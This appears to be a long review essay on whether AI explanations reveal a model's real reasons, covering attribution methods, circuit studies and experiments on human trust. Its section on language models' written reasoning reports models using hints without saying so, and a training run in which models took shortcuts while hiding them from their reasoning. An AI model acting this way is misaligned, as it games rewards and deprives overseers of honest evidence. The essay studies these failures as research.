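To test whether explanations reveal shortcuts, researchers need models whose reasons they already know. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, made such models by adding a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to one class of training images. The models were trained to estimate age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knee X-rays or identify dog breeds.

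The researchers then checked that each model had learned to rely on the signal. They added the signal to images that the model had put in other classes and counted how many moved to the signal's class. If more than 85 percent did, they concluded that the model relied on the signal. They also trained normal models, for which the figure was below 10 percent for every signal.

Next they gave the models images with the tag and scored how similar each heat map was to an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. The score is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones.

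| Method | Hands, model uses the tag | Hands, model ignores the tag | Dogs, model uses the tag | Dogs, model ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heat maps highlighted the tag both when the model used it and when the model ignored it, and on the dog photographs the scores were nearly the same in both cases. A developer who saw the tag highlighted would therefore have little reason to conclude that the model relied on it. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

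A developer who does not suspect a tag will probably look at ordinary images, which have no tag for a heat map to highlight. On these images, the maps from models that used the tag differed from those of normal models (for three of the four methods, the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42). But the difference did not reveal that the models used a tag, and developers seldom have a normal version of their model for comparison.

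Adebayo and colleagues tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a user-defined concept. It could detect the tag and the stripes, but only when someone thought to define them as concepts. The other method ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. It too could detect the signal only when someone chose an image that contained it.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog classifier. For classifiers with a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation, so the explanations raised some doubt but did not lead people to reject the classifier. When the researchers warned people about possible shortcuts, only those using TCAV rejected it, with a median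 rating of 2.

These results seem to conflict with the newsgroup study, in which LIME exposed words like "Posting" to people who had no warning, probably because the newsgroup posts contained the telltale words. Explanations work best when the shortcut is visible, present in the example and obviously silly. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) presents a more optimistic view of detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task, and according to its subtitle some of them "may be effective".

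### Equal attributions, opposite behaviour

Better software would not remove every problem with attribution scores, because some follow from what the scores measure. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the scores of all the features add up to the model's output for this input minus its average output on a baseline, such as the training data or a blank image.
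- **Linearity:** if the model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get on its own.

SHAP and integrated gradients, two of the most widely used methods, have both. Many researchers regard these properties as an advantage over simpler methods.

Suppose a lender's model uses only income. The applicant earns 50,000 euros, and the baseline is a person who earns 20,000 euros. Because income is the only feature, completeness requires its score to equal f(applicant) − f(baseline). The table gives the probability of approval under four possible models, each linear between the incomes shown.

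| Model | 20,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 | 60,000 | Score for income | Effect of earning 10,000 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.3 | Raises the probability |
| B | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | +0.3 | Lowers it |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.3 | None |
| D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | None |

An applicant who learns that income contributed +0.3 cannot tell whether a higher income would help, because the score compares the applicant with a distant baseline and doesn't show how the prediction changes at nearby incomes. Models A, B and C have the same score even though they behave differently around 50,000 euros, and D's score differs from C's even though the two models behave identically there.

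Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen for any input and any feature under two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around the input and the baseline includes values outside the range of interest. The second is that the model could be any function from a rich family, one that can behave in any chosen way near the input and follow straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of ordinary size satisfy this. Then for every possible score and every possible local behaviour, some model has both. It follows that for any test based only on the scores,

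specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour that is present and specificity is the chance of not reporting one that is absent, each for the least favourable model. Someone who ignored the model and tossed a coin would get 0.5 for both, which is the same trade-off.

The theorem is about the worst case, so the researchers also tested the methods on real networks, training ten on each of eight standard datasets. They used each method to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, perhaps because networks learn simpler functions there. On images, no method did much better than guessing.

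*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. Suppose a model outputs 1 if two pixels are both bright and 0 otherwise. Darkening either pixel, or both, lowers the output by 1. No pair of separate scores can add up to the correct drop in all three cases. The paper proposes scoring groups of features instead, which works here because the two pixels can share a score of 1.

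Bilodeau and colleagues' remedy is to run the model on altered inputs. If the output cannot change faster than the feature does, then n random changes to a feature will reveal a dependence with a probability of at least 1 − (1 − 2ε/δ)ⁿ, where δ is the size of the range tested and ε is the smallest change in output that matters. With δ at 5 percent and ε at 1 percent, five runs give a 92 percent chance. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so checking ten pixels of a watermark together takes about 20,000. Like other targeted tests, this method is best for confirming a suspicion. People who want to hide a bad reason can also manipulate a model or its inputs to make the explanation look acceptable.

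### Many circuits for one answer

Circuit studies avoid some of these problems because researchers change the network's internal activity and measure what happens. But even if an account of a circuit passes such tests, it may not be the only explanation of the behaviour, because other accounts might pass them too.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute XOR using different algorithms. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check whether the first is 1 and the second 0, or the reverse.

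The researchers found 85 circuits in this network that computed XOR perfectly when the rest of the network was removed. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations in which every neuron acted as a logic gate. The researchers also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where changing the activity had exactly the effect each algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms. Choosing the smallest circuit still did not narrow the results to one explanation.

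Larger networks had more circuit interpretations. The median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers were widened from two to five neurons. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. In a bigger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

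The problem gets worse if researchers can use any translation between the network and the algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, a sufficiently complicated translation can match any neural network to any algorithm. Most researchers allow only linear translations, so their results depend on the assumption that networks store concepts linearly. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) therefore treats passing these tests as necessary for a valid interpretation and looks for further criteria.

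One reply is that an explanation need not be unique. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that lets them do this well.

Another reply is that circuits may look different without working differently. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Every prompt asked the model to continue a repeated sequence, but some used common words and others used rare ones. The circuits had different connections, yet those found with rare words also worked on common words, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 percent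 of their performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to follow two different rules, confirmed that each rule used different components, and found that their method could distinguish them.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reports a much less reassuring result from GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Mahale varied choices a competent analyst has to make, such as how to switch off a component and how to score a circuit, using only settings from published software. A fixed program turned each of the 7,561 usable circuits into the kind of statement a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Two analysts with different settings would file different statements 73 percent of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to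 early layers, and the next most common to late layers.

These circuits were different mechanisms rather than versions of the same one. The median pair shared 4 percent of their connections, and their behaviour agreed barely more than expected by chance. Even when Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and asked only which part of the model was responsible, 27 percent of pairs disagreed, compared with 38 percent for random circuits.

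The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and varied the inputs. In Mahale's data, standardizing how circuits were scored reduced the disagreement most, while standardizing the prompts or the random sample of examples hardly reduced it. The choice of method therefore seems to matter more than the choice of examples, though Mahale studied only one model and one task.

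Overlapping mechanisms also appear in newer models. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked three small language models two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to the villain, Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activity with values from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step, Simba in this example. This usually changed the model's preferred answer to the intermediate one. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. Among the questions where replacing all 12 changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone for 3 of 10 questions in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in the third.

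Another experiment shows how easily researchers could mislabel such a group. Yavuz found 12 neurons that seemed to help a model name capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. But replacing their values with the ones they had for other capitals changed almost nothing. The model needed the neurons to be active, but the experiment gave no evidence that they held information about any particular city.

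People checking for a bad reason seldom need to know the exact circuit. In every correct account of the XOR network, the output depends on both inputs. Similarly, many different circuits might show that a classifier uses gender, and someone checking only for that can ignore how the circuits differ. Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers should claim only what all the explanations that fit their evidence have in common. They compare the problem to examining two iron filings, one of them magnetized. More looking or weighing won't show which one is magnetized, but a magnet would.

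### What language models write about their reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a reader may assume that this text describes the process that produced the answer. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, give the example of two models that both conclude that a doctor should break a patient's confidence to prevent harm. One weighs consequences throughout, while the other starts from duty, moves to character and ends with harms and benefits. Because both models reach the same answer, a reader can't tell from the answer whether either text describes what led to it.

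Researchers test whether a model reports its real reasons by adding an influence to the prompt and checking whether the model mentions it. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) describes such tests on models that are now long out of date. In one version, the right answer to every worked example in the prompt was option A. The models began to favour A on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it. Across the influences tested, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the biased answers, and only one mentioned the influence.

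Later models learned through trial and reward to reason at length before answering, and many researchers hoped that this reasoning would be more faithful. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave two of these models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as the user's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's formatting. When the hint changed a model's answer to the one it suggested, they checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint.

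| Model | All hints | Hints involving improper behaviour, such as using leaked answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | 20% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 39% | 29% |

The same researchers trained a model in six settings where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. It learned to follow the hint on more than 99 percent of prompts, and in five of the six settings it mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time. Rewarding correct answers on hard problems made the reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off.

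These models are more than a year old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. A model can also easily use a hint without writing anything down. When a model can solve a problem only by writing out the steps, the text is better evidence, because the answer depends on it. But there may be fewer such problems as models improve. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues, OpenAI, November 2026) found that the ability to reason without writing out the steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

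A model can also describe a method it did not use. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the rough size of the sum. Another computed the sum's last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together these produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

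The model's description of how it adds is a correct account of how people add. The model probably learned this description from text written by people and learned to add separately, with nothing in its training to make the two match. That would explain the mismatch without any intention to deceive. The evidence for how the model actually adds comes from a circuit study, so it is less certain than an experiment in which researchers put a hint in the prompt and know what they added.

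### Penalizing the report instead of the reason

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. The fall therefore did not mean that the model took fewer shortcuts. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

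Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. A penalty on written reasoning applies only when the model takes a shortcut and also mentions it, so its frequency is

P(shortcut) × P(mention, given a shortcut)

Suppose a developer penalizes a model whenever it mentions taking a shortcut. If the model takes a shortcut on 20 percent of tasks and mentions it 90 percent of the time, the penalty applies to 18 percent of tasks. The model can reduce this to 9 percent by taking shortcuts on only 10 percent of tasks, or by taking as many as before and mentioning only 45 percent of them. If the shortcuts also earn a reward, the second change gives the model a higher score, and the developer loses half of the evidence that the model takes shortcuts.

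Training on explanations therefore changes a model's reasons only if the explanations continue to reflect those reasons. When a model can reach an answer without writing a particular sentence in its chain of thought, that sentence need not reflect the computation behind the answer. The right-reasons penalty uses an explanation more closely connected to the computation, because a program calculates the gradient from the model itself. Even so, the networks that Dembinsky and colleagues trained on corrected attribution scores gave much better explanations but behaved only slightly better. A developer can avoid this problem by removing a feature from the network or from the training data. This changes what the model can use without training on the explanation, so the explanation can still serve as a check.

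### Models with known reasons

Tests on models whose true reasons are known by design could settle how far to trust each kind of report. With the planted tags and hints, for example, researchers knew the true reasons, so they could count how often an explanation was wrong instead of judging whether it looked sensible.

A model does not always learn to use a planted signal. Before treating the signal as a known reason for the model's predictions, researchers have to confirm that the model relies on it by adding it to other images, as Adebayo and colleagues did. In other respects, the tests can follow the design proposed for comparing testers with and without explanations, which includes clean models and keeps the planted shortcuts secret.

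For circuits, researchers need to know how a model computes its answer as well as which inputs affect it. The small models that Makou and colleagues trained on two rules nearly meet this requirement, and analysts with different methods and settings could try to recover the rules independently. For written reasoning, researchers could deliberately repeat Google's accident. They would plant a shortcut, penalize one copy of the model for mentioning it and another for taking it, and measure from behaviour alone how often each copy still used it.

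A good result would apply most directly to shortcuts like the planted ones, such as a hospital tag, which is a single feature with a clear effect. A model trained on ordinary data may combine hundreds of weak signals that nobody has named. Researchers can make the test harder by planting several shortcuts at once, spreading them over many features and mixing them with useful information. The error rates would then show where each method stops working.

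## Do explanations lead people to trust the right predictions?

An accurate explanation of a model's reasons helps doctors or loan officers only if it changes which predictions they accept. Many experiments measure whether people trust a model more after seeing explanations. More trust is an improvement only if people place it in correct predictions, so researchers need to measure how often people accept correct predictions and how often they accept wrong ones.

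### Two rates of acceptance

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right in a share p of cases. If a person accepts its right answers at rate a and its wrong answers at rate b, and gives the opposite answer whenever they reject one, then

the person's accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b)

Suppose a model is right about 80 patients out of 100. Without explanations, a doctor accepts 60 of the 80 right answers and 10 of the 20 wrong ones, and so diagnoses 70 patients correctly. With explanations, the doctor accepts 72 right answers and 16 wrong ones, and diagnoses 76 correctly. Trust and accuracy have both risen, but the doctor now catches only 4 of the model's mistakes instead of 10. Accepting every answer would have given 80 correct diagnoses, so the doctor has improved only by coming closer to accepting everything the model predicts.

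*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found that in earlier studies favouring explanations, the model alone was more accurate than people using it with explanations. In one study, people working alone were 51.1 percent accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews. Their accuracy rose to 74.6 percent with a model and its explanations, but the model alone reached 87.0 percent.

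Jacovi and colleagues propose a test for whether trust is warranted, meaning caused by the model's trustworthiness. Researchers measure people's trust, make the model better or worse (for example, by replacing its outputs with correct answers or by damaging it), and measure trust again. The more the trust changes, the more of it was warranted. Ferrario and Loi, in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, point out that passing such a test does not justify any particular level of trust. If a model's accuracy falls from 95 to 60 percent and people's acceptance falls from 99 to 90 percent, their trust has fallen with the accuracy but is still far too high. An experiment therefore also needs the two acceptance rates.

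Researchers learn little about trust from a questionnaire about an easy task, because people who can see the answer themselves do not depend on the model. Jacovi and colleagues judged that only two or three of seven text datasets used to study explanations involved both real effort for the reader and some harm from a mistake. People's answers can also differ from their behavior, and researchers have not always distinguished the two. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, found no agreed definition of appropriate trust and some confusion between trust and reliance.

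### Changing the model and the explanation together

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, came close to running this test. Their participants marked 15 tweets as offensive or harmless, then marked them again while seeing a classifier's answers. The classifier was right 97, 76 or 3 percent of the time. Some people also saw four words highlighted in each tweet, either the words that decided the classifier's answer or words picked at random. The table shows the average score on a trust questionnaire for the 286 people with valid answers.

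| Classifier's accuracy | No explanation | Faithful explanation | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Reported trust was higher for more accurate classifiers, and explanations never raised it. But with the best classifier, people who saw no explanation changed a right answer to the classifier's wrong one in 6 percent of possible cases. The rate was 17 percent for people who saw random words and 36 percent for those who saw faithful explanations. These figures are rough because each group had only about 30 people, and each person had about one chance to make this mistake. The task was also easy and had no stakes. Still, nothing in these results suggests that a faithful explanation protects people from a wrong answer.

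### Reading the model's own formula

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues avoided the problem of unfaithful explanations by showing people the model itself. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some saw its formula and others only its output. The formula used either eight features or two, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Both versions predicted the same price for nearly every apartment, so differences in participants' behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

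People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at working out what the model would predict. In the first experiment, they also said they were more confident in the model than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model's predictions no more closely than that group did. Following them more closely would have helped, because the model was more accurate than they were.

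The researchers then showed people an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its price was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The same effect appeared in a second experiment with lower prices, but not in a third, where people wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments before they saw the model. In a fourth experiment the effect returned, but it disappeared when a message warned people about the unusual combination of rooms.

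Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers on the screen kept people from noticing what was odd about the apartment. The harm from transparency therefore depends on how people do the task. The lack of any benefit was more consistent. Only the first three experiments compared the simple, visible model with the eight-feature black box, and people relied on the visible model no more wisely in any of them.

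### Explanations compared with a confidence score

Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other. They recruited 1,626 people, who judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The model got 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the questions right. For the reviews, the researchers paid a bonus that nobody could earn by copying the model.

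Everyone who had the model's help saw its answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was either words highlighted by LIME or a phrase chosen by one of the researchers. For the logic questions, a researcher wrote a short argument for the model's answer, based on a test-preparation book.

In all three tasks, people with the model did better than either people or the model alone, but adding explanations to the model's confidence score did not significantly improve their performance. On beer reviews, people were right 89 percent of the time with the confidence score alone and 88 percent when LIME also highlighted words supporting the model's answer. Explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when that answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The logic questions showed the same pattern.

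Book reviews were an exception. When the model was wrong about a review, explaining its answer raised people's accuracy by 5 percent. People working alone had found most of those cases easy, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that people using the model learned to rely on it less after seeing a few obvious mistakes.

They also tried giving reasons for both possible answers whenever the model was unsure. People then agreed with these uncertain answers less often, but doubting an answer does not tell someone which one is right, and their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

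### Clinicians with a biased model

Regulators have hoped that doctors will use explanations to notice when a medical model is wrong. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each reviewed descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The clinicians saw some predictions from a reasonably accurate model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps as explanations of the predictions.

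| What clinicians saw | Accuracy compared with 73.0% unaided |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 percentage points of accuracy that clinicians lost when using the biased model, and that gain could have been due to chance. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the trial does not rule out a moderate benefit. But even a 7-point gain would have left clinicians less accurate than they were without any model.

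One biased model rated patients aged 80 or over as likely to have pneumonia. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the model's heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. To spot the bias, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, work out that bone reveals age, and conclude that the model was using age as a sign of pneumonia. A sentence stating this would have been easier to use, but the trial did not include one.

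The result also matters to patients, who have to trust the doctor and the model together. Ferrario and Loi argue that explanations can do little to justify a doctor's own trust in a model but might give the public grounds to trust the two together. That would require explanations to help doctors catch the model's mistakes, and there was little sign that these heat maps did.

Good studies of this kind are scarce. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of its studies (15.7 percent) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans three times. They were right 82.5 percent of the time on their own, 87.7 percent with a model's predictions, and 88.5 percent when heat maps were added. The gain from the heat maps was not statistically significant, even though the surgeons saw them last and any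 practice effect should have raised that score.

### Explanations that a language model writes

Language models can explain a prediction in fluent sentences, which are easier to understand than a heat map but may also make a wrong prediction more convincing. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared such explanations, written to be more or less persuasive, with predictions alone. The explanations led people to rely on the predictions more but did not make their decisions more accurate on average. People who saw only the predictions already relied more on right ones than on wrong ones. Explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones.

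Greater reliance on a model may bring no visible gain in accuracy, partly because people also accept more of its wrong predictions. If a model is right three-quarters of the time and explanations raise acceptance of both right and wrong predictions by 4 points, accuracy rises by 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 4 = 2 points, a gain that would be easy to miss in an experiment. The gain is smaller if acceptance of wrong predictions rises by more than 4 points.

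The 2026 results agree with Bansal and colleagues' finding from six years earlier, even though the explanations were very different. They also agree with a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which found that explanations based on features or rules often do not improve decisions more than the prediction alone does. However, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) lists several studies in which explanations improved accuracy or made reliance more appropriate, and describes the findings on different styles of explanation as contradictory. In one study it cites, similar examples helped people predict incomes when the model was right, while lists of important features tended to increase overreliance when it was wrong.

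Explanations sometimes help, but the finding that has held up is that they often make people accept more of a model's predictions without making them better at telling which ones are wrong.

### Whether developers and auditors do better

Defenders of explanations can reply that these experiments tested the wrong audience. A doctor has to judge one prediction at a time, and a model with bad reasons is often right. A developer or auditor judges the whole model, can test a suspicion further, and needs to find a shortcut only once to protect every user. The newsgroup and husky studies asked people to judge whole models, and explanations seemed to help. Transparency also helped Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues design the apartment that their model mispriced, because the formula showed them how much it overvalued bathrooms.

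Professionals do not always use explanations so well. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. Each used one of two tools, which either displayed the curves of an additive model or calculated SHAP scores for a more complex model. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. In one, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing values with the average. Only 4 of the 11 noticed this, and participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems. One participant saw the jump in predicted income at 38 and remarked, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

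The same researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists and gave about half of them scrambled explanations, in which the least important features appeared as the most important. The scrambled group had less confidence in the model than the others did but rated it just as ready for release. Few people in either group could explain what the scores on the charts meant. Those who read the additive model's charts answered more questions correctly than those who used SHAP, and were more suspicious when the charts were scrambled. This supports Rudin's preference for models that need no separate explanation.

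A later experiment counts more strongly against this reply. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, gave 119 machine-learning practitioners questions about a dataset and a model. Those with charts from interpretability tools spent about a fifth as much time on the task as those without, and their answers were 17 percent less accurate. Interactive tools did not solve the problem. The researchers think people stop at the first plausible answer. For example, suppose a model predicts that a 37-year-old *Titanic* passenger survived, and someone is asked what would have changed the prediction. They might answer "being 70", because older passengers were less likely to survive, and overlook that this passenger was travelling first class.

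Experience may help. In the 2020 survey, people who had used machine learning for longer rated the model as less ready for release. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) observed and interviewed 23 data scientists for *From Curiosity to Caution* and found that experts used interpretability tools more cautiously than novices. But in the 2024 experiment, experience did not stop people from settling for plausible answers. Developers have caught serious faults by reading explanations, but these experiments suggest that many would miss them.

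### Unfaithful explanations and the cost of checking

Inaccurate explanations are another possible cause of these results, but they could account for only two of the studies. Bansal and colleagues used LIME, and Jabbour's team used heat maps. Both kinds of method can misrepresent a model's reasons, which would make it hard for people to learn when to distrust it. The other studies used accurate explanations. The apartment formula was the model's entire calculation, and the additive model's curves were also exact. Papenmeier and colleagues checked that their faithful highlights were enough to reproduce nearly all of the classifier's answers. Accurate explanations did not reliably protect people from mistakes in any of these cases.

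A better explanation of the disappointing results may be that checking took too much effort. Highlighted words in a review do not show that the review is positive, so a careful reader still has to read the whole thing. A persuasive argument for one answer to a logic question still leaves the reader to test the other answers. If checking takes as long as doing the task alone, people have little reason to check.

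Bansal and colleagues' results fit this account. Explanations helped people catch mistakes on the book reviews, where most of the mistakes were easy to see, and hurt on the other two tasks. But the researchers noticed this pattern afterwards, and other differences between the tasks could have caused it. The apartment experiments provide better evidence, because the researchers deliberately added the warning that made the problem easy to spot. The warning helped people correct the model's price whether or not they could see the formula, and with it both groups did about equally well. It gave people the reason they needed to look at the apartment, and the formula added nothing to that.

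### An experiment with true and swapped reasons

None of these studies isolates how seeing a model's true reasons affects decisions that matter. An experiment could do so with two models whose reasons the researchers know because they built them. Both would predict a diagnosis from a patient's records, one using accepted signs of the disease and the other relying partly on a shortcut such as age. The researchers would confirm this by changing the patient's age and checking whether each model's prediction changes. Clinicians would then judge cases that take effort, including some where the shortcut gives the right answer and some where it misleads.

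The researchers would randomly assign clinicians to one model and to one of four displays:

- the prediction and its confidence;
- the same, with the model's true reasons in a plain sentence;
- the same, with the other model's reasons in an equally plausible sentence;
- the same, with a warning when the patient is unusual and no reasons.

Clinicians would get no feedback on their answers, because with feedback they could learn from a model's mistakes how reliable it is, as Bansal and colleagues' participants could. Parts of this design already exist. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes giving clinicians shuffled explanations without telling them. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, doctors examined mannequins simulating sepsis patients and prescribed treatment after getting safe or unsafe advice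 from an AI system.

If true reasons improve how clinicians rely on the models, clinicians who see them should reject more of the second model's wrong predictions while accepting about as many of its right ones. Swapped reasons should not have this effect, and should make clinicians needlessly suspicious of the sound model. If true and swapped reasons both just raise acceptance, clinicians are responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content. If the warning works as well as the true reasons, hospitals could show clinicians the warning and leave the reasons to auditors.

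The experiment would have to be large. With 457 clinicians, Jabbour's trial could measure the benefit of heat maps only to within about 5 points either way. Halving that margin would take about 1,800 clinicians, or many more cases from each of them.
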